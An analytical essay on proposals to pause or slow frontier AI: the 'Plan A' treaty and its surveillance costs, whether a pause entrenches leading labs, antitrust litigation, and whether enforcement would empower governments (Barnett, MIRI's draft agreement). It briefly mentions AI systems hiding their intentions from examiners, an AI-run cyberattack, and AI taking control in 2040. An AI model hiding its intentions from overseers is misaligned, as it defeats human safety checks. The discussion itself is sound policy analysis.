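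The team that proposed the deal isn't confident it would last. In a comment on Zvi's review, someone writing as a member of the team put the chance that it would dissolve or seriously degrade by 2040 at about 50 per cent. The same person gave a secret project only about a 10 per cent chance of building AI better than top human experts by then without being detected. The team therefore worries much more about a breakdown than about cheating, and the risk of a breakdown is one reason it doesn't propose a longer delay. Alexander cites as precedents the arms control treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades before they lapsed, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely survived two years.

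Governments couldn't carry out the whole plan today. David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* on 1 December that the technical tools for checking what data centres are doing aren't ready. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. That might stop the leading companies, but it would also prevent companies that were behind from using the time to train better models.

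### Who settles disputes

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* mainly criticizes the plan for containing only half of a deal. The plan explains in detail how each government could see the other's compute and destroy it, but says almost nothing about how the two would agree on what to allow.

In an example the critique takes from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills while people are using it. This could be very valuable, but it would undermine safety checks done before a model's release. American regulators want to ban it, while Chinese regulators think it's fine. The US president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, countries in the scenario ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

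International agreements are usually meant to replace that kind of contest with something more predictable. One example in the critique is the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures should allow outcomes that a pure balance of power would not. The plan has no such procedure. According to the critique, this may be because there is no obvious way to break a tie between two main parties, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

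Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. Even without one, he thinks open research and mutual vulnerability would be significantly better than the present, when nobody outside the companies can see what they are training. The comparison with today is persuasive, but the spread of power would still be limited, because two leaders could decide what ten companies with similar AI were allowed to build.

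China would also need a reason to sign. The authors argue that it would be losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The critique estimates the American lead in AI models at about eight months, but leaves open whether the lead will last or be decisive. It adds that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo accepts that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realise how dangerous a gap of a few months could be. If China caught up, the United States might want the deal more, because the side falling behind usually has more to gain. Some commentators in Zvi's review think China would accept equality but never a permanent American lead, while Washington would insist on keeping one. A deal that preserved the American lead would also do much less to spread power between countries.

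### What governments could read

To verify the deal, inspectors need access to computers that do far more than train AI. According to the critique, the plan would route nearly all inference (running trained models) through hardware with optical taps, where governments could read the data as plain text. The authors expect most of the economy to depend on AI, so the same taps could expose business plans, political strategy and private conversations.

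The plan does protect some use through zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of what people ask or what the AI answers. According to the critique, the scenario caps the hardware for this at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip). Another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic form of the protection, and 100 billion with none. If all three categories reached their caps, about one millionth of the total hardware would be fully private.

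That ratio measures hardware, and chatting with an assistant takes far less compute than designing a factory, so the share of conversations that stay private could be much higher. But 100,000 chips for eight billion people is one chip for every 80,000 people, which supports the critique's claim that only small and comparatively weak models could run privately.

Alexander thinks critics exaggerate how much would change. He compares the chip rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which require makers and sellers to register and accept inspections but haven't turned the country into a police state. He points out that companies already monitor their users. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user to the police months before that person killed eight people in Canada. A plan that includes zero data retention for consumers could therefore give some people more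 privacy than they have now.

The comparison with Xanax applies to the rules on owning and selling chips more than to what inspectors could read once the chips were running. One participant in the online exchange argued that the American government can already, in theory, access any conversation with a closed model or with an open model on a large cloud service. Another replied that officials now have to demand records from a company and give a reason, so abuse would require them to lie to a third party. Direct access to the hardware would remove that step and the company's chance to object or go to court.

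The remaining safeguard would be a model that people run on their own machines, but the plan bans training new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would track down existing copies. Alexander calls the ban a real loss, though perhaps a small one. Today's best open models cost more than $100 million to train, and if their successors cost $10 billion, companies might stop giving them away anyway. The critique predicts that governments will ban open models too early in any case, but argues that this is no reason to stop fighting for them. Medium-sized companies can run open models on servers they control, and customers can buy access from firms that specialise in privacy. As with strong encryption, people benefit from having the option even if they never use it, and they also benefit because using it doesn't make anyone look suspicious.

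Kokotajlo conceded that the plan "would still work OK" without the ban and with a much larger share of private use, and asked whether those changes would satisfy the critic. He still maintained that abuse of power would be easier under every alternative except a full shutdown. However, one of the plan's authors acknowledged that dropping the ban would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually, and hoped that the defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst outcomes.

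Zvi, who doesn't endorse the plan but wants people to develop it, thinks much of this dispute is about whether superintelligence is coming. Critics who don't expect it think the plan would give governments new powers to fight an imaginary threat. Zvi agrees that the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. The argument about power also depends on expecting superintelligence, because few people would accept this much monitoring to prevent a takeover they consider impossible.

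### A version that keeps the power

Even someone who likes the plan might doubt that governments would adopt it as written. One commenter argued that every plan for spreading power has a nearly identical version in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves. Plan A without the privacy rules is an example. The commenter said it would always be rational for companies and governments to choose that version, and that only a full shutdown would avoid the problem. Alexander raises a similar worry that a less idealistic government could ban open weights and leave out the open research that was supposed to make up for the ban.

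"Always" is too strong, since the signatories are rivals with good reasons to hold each other to parts of the deal. The United States would object if China hid chips or trained a model above the ceiling. But it has much less reason to object if Beijing reads Chinese users' private conversations, and China's incentives are the same in reverse. The critique points out that the plan has elaborate ways to stop a country from leaving but nothing comparable to protect privacy. Public access to research is also poorly protected, because the two governments could satisfy each other by exchanging research secretly.

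Kokotajlo accepts that governments might start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but says the same could happen under the other plans. He adds that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than one global dictator. Another participant suggests that competition could protect privacy. Companies with equally capable models would have to compete on something else, such as privacy, and European governments that wanted to process state secrets with AI would have reason to audit one another. The critic doubts that foreigners would get the same protection.

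Governments could also use the deal against rivals at home. Zvi's review discusses *Selective Optimism*, a critique by Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before its release. Ngo warns that a deal imposed from the top could easily become a way to consolidate domestic power. An American president who controlled which companies received chips would have a lot of power over them, and could justify that control by pointing to China. Ngo thinks a treaty would be more robust if it grew out of existing domestic regulation.

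Ngo has a similar concern about the scenario's ending, in which people begin to trust AI systems in 2039 and hand over ultimate control in 2040. Alexander says human governments would still make policy, while AI would control things like nuclear weapons and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Ngo thinks most people couldn't understand and consent to such a change that quickly, and that internationally coordinated regulators would end up making a decision that should belong to each country's citizens.

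According to Alexander, the authors want Congress and the president to share control over the speed of AI progress. *Additional research for Plan A*, their list of unfinished work, includes American domestic governance. The president would negotiate the treaty and run the agencies that enforce it, so Congress would probably need to settle its own powers before the signing, while it could still refuse approval.

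## The argument that a pause protects the leading companies

Plan A combines its ceiling with open research because a slowdown doesn't spread power by itself. Many opponents of a pause even expect it to strengthen the leading companies. In June 2026, after Anthropic said the world should have the option to pause, Constellation Research analyst Holger Mueller said a freeze "would certainly help Anthropic to maintain its leading position" in selling AI to businesses (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). NPR reported in September that an "AI freeze" could make the largest firms larger.

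This argument usually mixes three claims: that stopping everybody preserves today's ranking, that the costs of testing and licensing fall hardest on small firms, and that leading companies will help write the rules in their own favour. A policy can have any of these effects without the others. For example, a six-month pause with no testing or licensing requirements would preserve the ranking without costing small firms much, while a licensing system could let everyone keep training and still drive small developers out.

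### What a freeze keeps in place

Under a general freeze, customers who want the best model have to keep buying it from the same company, because even a rival that would soon have overtaken that company can't train a better one. Rivals can still compete on price, speed and the products they build around their models.

The leader may also get richer during the freeze. In a made-up example, suppose the leader takes in $50 billion a year, a follower takes in $10 billion, and each spends half its revenue running its existing models. With no training runs to pay for, the leader would save $50 billion in two years and the follower $10 billion. If companies could still buy chips during the freeze, the leader could end it with a much larger advantage in compute than it had at the start.

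Whether a freeze entrenches the leading company depends on what would have happened without it. If companies would have kept overtaking one another, a freeze protects whoever is in front. If AI research is about to speed up tenfold, continued racing could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, and a freeze would prevent that. Mueller regards self-improving AI as only theoretical, so it makes sense that he thinks a freeze would mainly help the leader. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could accept everything he says about business customers and still think that the followers gain more from stopping.

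Only a general freeze fully protects the leading companies. A slowdown protects them less, a frontier-only cap lets followers catch up, and a leader that pauses alone loses some of its lead.

### What the rules cost

Many compliance costs are about the same for a small firm as for a large one. Suppose tests, lawyers and paperwork cost $5 million per model (again an invented figure). That would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million one. The 5 per cent would be a nuisance but would probably not stop the smaller developer. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for $500,000 would have to spend ten times that on compliance, and would probably give up.

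State laws in the US already have a mild version of this effect. Colorado and Utah require different disclosures about AI, so a company that operates in both needs two compliance processes. According to an article in AI Frontiers, a publication on AI policy, big companies with legal teams can manage this, but the relative cost is much higher for start-ups. The article found no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once. Chilson (2025) argued more broadly in testimony to the US House of Representatives that policymakers can best increase competition by removing old regulatory barriers and not adding new ones.

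The best measurements of this effect come from studies of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

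A study of phone apps found a larger and longer-lasting effect on small producers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that GDPR drove about a third of available apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Fewer entrants don't necessarily mean that a few firms gained control of the market.

Some of this probably carries over to AI. Websites chose to drop smaller vendors, and a hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier might be just as cautious if regulators could suspend a model at short notice. But the GDPR covers small firms as well as large ones, while most pause proposals apply only to the biggest training runs. The recovery in 2018 may not carry over either, because a small vendor could win back lost customers, whereas a developer that can't get a licence has nothing to sell. Neither study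 is evidence about a freeze, because the GDPR didn't forbid anyone to improve a product.

Compliance costs matter most in a regulatory pause, which ends when an agency can vet new models, and in any slowdown that relies on licences. A short freeze would add little to small firms' compliance costs by comparison, although developers would still have to prove that they had stopped.

### Who writes them

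In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because it can keep newcomers out. From 1935, for example, an American trucking firm needed a federal certificate to carry goods between states. Existing truckers got theirs easily and could then object to newcomers' applications, until Congress loosened the system in 1980. A licensing system for AI could work the same way if it approved the models already on sale and required every new developer to prove that its model was safe.

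Leading AI companies are close to the people who would write such rules. Altman said in July that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", Axios reported. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). But early in 2026 that group was fighting others that OpenAI's investors had funded, and an industry can't easily capture a regulator while its members disagree about whether they want one.

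Critics direct the charge at Anthropic more than at anyone else. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and informal adviser to President Trump, has accused the company of a "regulatory capture agenda". In his account, Anthropic spreads fear in order to bring in heavy regulation, which would in effect ban cheaper open-source models and push customers towards its own. Yann LeCun made a similar accusation in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. (Meta had published its own models' weights for years, so LeCun's employer had an interest in the outcome too.)

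The timing of Anthropic's statement in June added to the suspicion. Only days earlier, Anthropic, then worth $965 billion, had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Rob Enderle, another analyst whom SiliconANGLE quoted, thought that Anthropic was hyping its progress to investors.

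Doom marketing and regulatory capture are different accusations. Regulatory capture requires rules, but a company can talk about dangerous AI to impress investors without needing a pause, and might dread one. Evidence that Anthropic was advertising to investors is therefore not much evidence that it was trying to shut out competitors.

Amodei answered Sacks in an October 2025 statement. He said that damaging start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported exempting smaller firms from California's law on frontier AI. The law's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply addresses the charge about start-ups reasonably well but the charge about open models less well, because some of the strongest open models come from big companies that a revenue threshold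 wouldn't exempt.

In an interview with CBS, Amodei also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave that as one reason for favouring regulation. Asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." But even if he sincerely wants elected officials to decide, he may still advise them. Regulators may end up with rules that suit Anthropic just because its staff know more about frontier models than the regulators' staff do.

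Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's. He asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" if the government enforced it strongly. Both could be right, but about different rules. A requirement to test models before release might suit a rich company, while a long halt to training could ruin one that had borrowed heavily on the promise of better models. The capture argument is therefore much stronger against light regulation that raises the cost of entry than against a strict pause.

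One useful test of the argument is the industry-funded AI standards body that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026. Such a body wouldn't preserve today's ranking of companies, since they could keep training while they met the standards. Fees based on revenue or compute would barely affect small firms, but a flat charge per model would burden them most.

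The danger is that the companies funding the body could shape its rules. Google would be one of the main funders and would also have to meet the standards. If the largest funders chose the staff or could threaten to withdraw their money, the body might define safety as whatever those companies already do. For example, it might require security measures that are possible only for a company that keeps its model weights on its own servers.

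Industry funding doesn't always lead to industry control. American brokerage firms fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which inspects and fines them. Membership is compulsory for most of them, a federal agency has to approve its rules, and small firms have reserved seats on its board. An AI standards body with those features would be much harder to capture than a voluntary association of frontier developers. The risk of capture would grow if the body could also decide when a pause should begin or end, because its largest funders could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the date.

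### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that the companies made a horizontal agreement (one between direct competitors) to slow the improvement of their products, and that this violates section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

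The plaintiffs base their case almost entirely on public statements, and say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down for the sake of safety. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating for weeks. The complaint contains no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses.

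The plaintiffs object to private agreement between the companies, which they say would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't mind if each company decides by itself to slow down or if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if self-serving agreements between powerful companies determine how safe it is. Rowley evidently fears both uncontrolled AI and concentrated power, and thinks a pact between the leading companies would make both worse.

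Good intentions might not protect the companies in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true and said that anyone who thought competition was too dangerous should take the argument to Congress.

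But the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and several executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything. Lehane's remark is stronger evidence because it describes actual collaboration, although comparing safety tests for weeks would not amount to an agreement to delay products. The plaintiffs also trace the coordination to "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the government to act, and they say they don't object to asking for that. Finally, they would need to show how much better their subscriptions would have been without the alleged pact, which seems very hard.

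In an earlier case, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft for allegedly undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, the judge refused to send the dispute to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. That claim concerned a supplier's hold over a customer, so its dismissal is a poor guide to a case about an agreement between rivals.

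The suit against the four AI companies was still at an early stage in the autumn. On 3 October, Levine (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the court had not certified a class, so other subscribers had nothing to file.

The plaintiffs complain that products will improve more slowly. Even if they are right about everything, that is a different harm from the one that worries Sacks, which is that competitors will be shut out. Four companies that slowed down together by private agreement could not stop Meta or DeepSeek from passing them. The agreement would protect their position only if outsiders were also unable to advance, and the four would probably need a government to ensure that.

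### The waiver

Amodei expected the antitrust problem. He wrote in his essay that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, discussions between laboratories. Officials would not need to take part, but they would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work.

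The plaintiffs use both statements against the companies. They say Amodei's request shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent. Stan reports that the plaintiffs answer the request by saying that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency has ordered the companies to do any of this. If courts accept the plaintiffs' reasoning, a cautious company might avoid even asking whether a safety discussion is legal.

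Several writers had warned about this kind of caution before the lawsuit. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that laboratories could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust enforcement may deter them. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that Congress could protect safety collaboration by copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. CEI, a free-market think tank, wants regulators to specify safe harbours, which are kinds of cooperation that companies can pursue without fear of prosecution.

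There is little evidence that antitrust law has prevented safety work. The International Center for Law & Economics points to a joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, which covered only models that the companies had already released. Antitrust worries may be why unreleased models were left out, but rivals also have a commercial reason not to show each other unreleased products, and it's hard to tell which reason mattered more.

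Opponents of an antitrust exemption fear that companies would use it for more than safety. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. Regulators could instead clarify the existing rules, and they are already revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In its series *The Prompt*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new guidelines should cover, and their answers included safe harbours, information sharing and AI collaborations.

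Clearer guidelines might be enough to let companies share test results or warn one another about a dangerous flaw, since neither requires them to agree on when to release anything. They would not be enough for a pause, because companies that jointly stop training have to agree on how much each will produce and when, which is the kind of agreement antitrust law is most meant to prevent. A waiver that allowed this would no longer be narrow, and Hawley's objection would fully apply to it.

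### The market without a pause

Supporters of regulation have two main replies to the claim that it entrenches the leading companies. The simpler is that lawmakers can exempt small developers. AI Frontiers notes that New York has limited some of its proposals to the largest frontier models, and the California law uses a revenue threshold. Such exemptions should protect most start-ups, which build products on other developers' models and fall far below the limit.

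Exemptions for smaller models do less for the few companies that might challenge the leaders. A developer that trains larger and larger models will cross the threshold at about the time it becomes a serious rival, and will then need the tests and lawyers that the leaders already have. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by phasing the duties in, or by having a public agency pay for a newcomer's tests. Frontier training is already so expensive that the extra cost would probably stop very few challengers who could otherwise afford to compete.

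The other reply is that the market favours the largest firms even without a pause. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, expects the industry to become less competitive over time because of how its supply chain works, the economics of development and the belief that bigger models are better. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* traces much of the advantage to cloud computing. Developers need more and more compute to train models and answer users' questions, so OpenAI partnered with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. On this view, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to win, whichever model becomes most popular.

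Some advocates of regulation argue the reverse, that a lack of regulation entrenches the leading companies. When Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025, Built In's *How Trump's 'Big Beautiful Bill' May Harm AI Development in the US* warned that this would all but guarantee the dominance of big technology companies. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each made well over $1 billion in 2024 and that no other company passed $100 million. That can't be true of AI as a whole, since Nvidia made far more from chips, but the gap between model sellers was certainly large. The revenue figures show that the market was concentrated while regulation was light, but not that state laws would have made it less concentrated.

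The market is also more open than CSET's forecast might suggest. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that open models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Chilson expects AI tools to help small teams compete with larger ones in many other industries. But a small film studio that uses AI tools still has to buy them, and its success doesn't weaken the company that sells them.

If compute is the main barrier to entry, the effect of a pause depends heavily on what happens to compute while it lasts. A limit on the size of training runs would make it cheaper to reach the frontier, since nobody could get ahead by spending ten times as much on a single run. That would help a developer with good researchers and a modest budget. Cloud companies could still profit from running existing models for customers during the pause. They could also keep buying chips, unless the rules prohibited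 it, and decide which developers could use them when training resumed.

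## The argument that enforcing a pause empowers governments

Only governments could make every AI company pause and check that they had all done so. Some people who dislike the power of AI companies oppose a pause because they expect enforcement to give governments a more dangerous kind of power, over what people may compute, research and publish.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argues that enforcing a long pause would probably take something close to a world government, which could abuse its powers or keep them permanently. Training AI gets cheaper every year, so the pause would have to cover more and more computers and people. Any country could get rich by breaking the pause, so enforcement would have to be worldwide.

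Barnett argued only against long pauses. He called a pause indefinite if it delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed end date. He put the chance of such a pause at 10 to 50 per cent. He was "quite uncertain" whether a brief pause would do more good than harm.

### How a temporary pause could last

Barnett describes three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could write one into law from the start, as many have done with human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that nobody manages to build it, even though building it is legal. His example of the third route is nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990. (One commenter blamed cost overruns and poor project management more than regulation.)

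Barnett's example of an extended pause is Germany's nuclear moratorium. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium and shut its oldest reactors. They never restarted, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The example is a little weaker because Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had extended its reactors' lives only a few months before the accident. It also supports only Barnett's point that a pause can be extended. Germany needed no new surveillance to enforce the moratorium, because nobody can run a nuclear power station in secret.

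Barnett expects governments to extend an AI pause too. If the law requires developers to prove that a system is safe, they might fail to do so for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. The overhang would grow, so ending the pause would look more dangerous the longer it lasted. People who want to protect their jobs might also campaign to keep the pause.

Some moratoriums end quickly. Biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, agreed on guidelines at a conference the next year and went back to work. They had set a condition they could meet. An AI pause with a fixed end date would be similar, but one that lasted until somebody proved superintelligence safe might never end.

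In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk of AI development stopping for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace also considers the downside of too much regulation tiny compared with the downside of too little. Barnett, who finds the arguments for catastrophe much less convincing, would weigh the two differently.

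A pause could also last without anyone enforcing it. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment drives AI progress in the short run and that investors are easily scared off, so the money might not return after a pause. If so, governments would have less to police, because few companies could afford to break the rules. But a state could still pay for its own project without investors.

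### Why enforcement would have to spread

Barnett estimates that training a human-level AI could eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs), which cost about $1 million in 2023. The 10^24 figure comes from an estimate of the brain's computing power and assumes that algorithms will one day learn as efficiently as people do. Since the brain runs on 12 watts, the finished system might also fit on a household device, and anyone with a copy could make more.

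Two trends lead in that direction. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Barnett calculates that even if an international ban raised hardware prices by 1,000 per cent, a decade of further progress could bring them back down. Algorithms improve faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

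Suppose a training run costs $1 billion when a pause begins, and hardware prices halve every two and a half years. The table shows roughly how much it would cost to reach the same capability later, depending on how much research into algorithms continues.

| Length of pause | No progress in algorithms | Algorithms improve 1.5 times a year | Algorithms improve three times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
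| 2 years | $570 million | $260 million | $64 million |
| 5 years | $250 million | $33 million | $1 million |
| 10 years | $63 million | $1.1 million | $1,100 |

After two years, only a well-funded organisation could afford the training run, regardless of progress in algorithms. After ten years, the run might cost as much as a small office building or as little as a laptop. Governments that wanted a long pause would therefore have to suppress research or monitor ordinary computers, and they might have to do both if the suppression was ineffective.

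The trends might not continue during a pause. One commenter pointed out that a ban that made hardware ten times as expensive would also discourage companies from improving it, since profits fund that work. This is a good objection to extrapolating the price of AI chips, but it applies less to algorithms, because researchers can make discoveries in small experiments and share them online.

Other critics of regulation add that the number of countries and organisations able to build or rent powerful AI is rising fast, so inspectors would have more to watch even if the rules stayed the same. They also doubt that researchers are close to a breakthrough in controlling AI. If they are right, the extra time from a pause might achieve little.

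### What a long pause would cover

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They have drafted an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The agreement describes what people who want a very long pause think it would require.

The agreement would require each country, within 120 days, to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

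The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

The upper threshold is less compute than DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so the ban would apply to systems weaker than the best models of 2025. Barnett thinks that this much compute could eventually produce human-level AI. The limit would therefore be safe only if algorithms remained much less efficient than the brain.

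That is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. Members would have to prevent work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. They couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Each country would need an agency to penalise researchers who broke these rules. The United States and China could interview researchers from any member country, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for intelligence agencies to plausibly track. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

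The MIRI team accepts the first step of Barnett's argument, that progress in algorithms would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. It thinks monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it worked, so it wants to stop the progress instead, though it says it isn't excited about restricting research. Barnett had considered restricting research and thought it would take worldwide monitoring and a police force to suppress "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

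An interviewer put a similar objection to David Krueger, an AI safety researcher and activist, in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. The interviewer argued that because AI systems are code and information, controls on them would conflict with the spirit of the First Amendment and perhaps its letter. Such controls have some precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, including private citizens. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. The precedent is also much narrower, since far fewer people design nuclear weapons than work in machine learning.

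### Who would run it, and how it could end

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, and they could add others. A technical body under a director-general would run inspections and adjust the rules. In an emergency, the director-general could change the thresholds for 30 days without the council's approval.

If a country suspected a secret project, it could request a challenge inspection. If the council approved the inspection by consensus, the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Smaller countries couldn't block an inspection, but the consensus rule would let the United States and China each block inspections of themselves. They would then have to rely on their own spies, satellites and whistleblowers to watch each other.

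Under MIRI's draft, punishments would begin with extra monitoring, loss of hardware and sanctions. If those failed, or if there was no time to try them, any member could sabotage a project through hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. This would apply even to countries that had never signed. The draft forbids using such attacks to take territory or change a regime. The council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto an unfavourable finding about their own attacks.

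The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Amendments would need the council's consensus. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules, but it would also let either founding member keep them in force after everyone else wanted them to end.

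They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers might need a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a solution to the concentration of power. Another possible condition is a single AI project under global monitoring. Ending the pause that way would give the most powerful technology to one institution, which could make who controls it even more important.

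### What MIRI says about abuse

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could use centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers for authoritarian purposes, but they think the present course is much riskier. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and little would stop them from making their power permanent. They propose to limit government abuse through shared international control, transparency and narrow legal powers.

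Their comparison, like the case for Plan A's monitoring, is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Even someone who expects it soon might worry that the draft's safeguards mostly protect governments from one another. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and a right to asylum, but a researcher whose own government used the rules to silence criticism could not appeal to any international court.

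Governments might also apply the rules less strictly to themselves. The agreement allows gentler inspections of sensitive facilities, and Scher and colleagues expect militaries and intelligence agencies to want them. Inspectors would still have to verify that nobody was training forbidden models there. But someone who fears governments more than companies would want the strictest inspections at military and intelligence facilities.

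### Would states accept that much control?

One commenter on Barnett's essay thought that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. On this view, an indefinite pause might require a global police state, but attempting a pause would barely raise the chance of getting one, because the pause would fail first.

Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the last century. These facts show that such governments are common, but not that a democracy would become one to keep an AI pause going. The commenter seems right about any open choice between the two.

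Governments might never face that choice openly, though. MIRI's draft lets the technical body lower the limit on unmonitored chips, and mentions that it might drop from sixteen H100s to eight. If training kept needing fewer chips, officials could justify each reduction as a small technical correction. The limit could fall low enough to cover household computers without anyone having voted to monitor them. In an existing autocracy, voters couldn't object anyway, and the government might welcome the excuse to monitor more computers.

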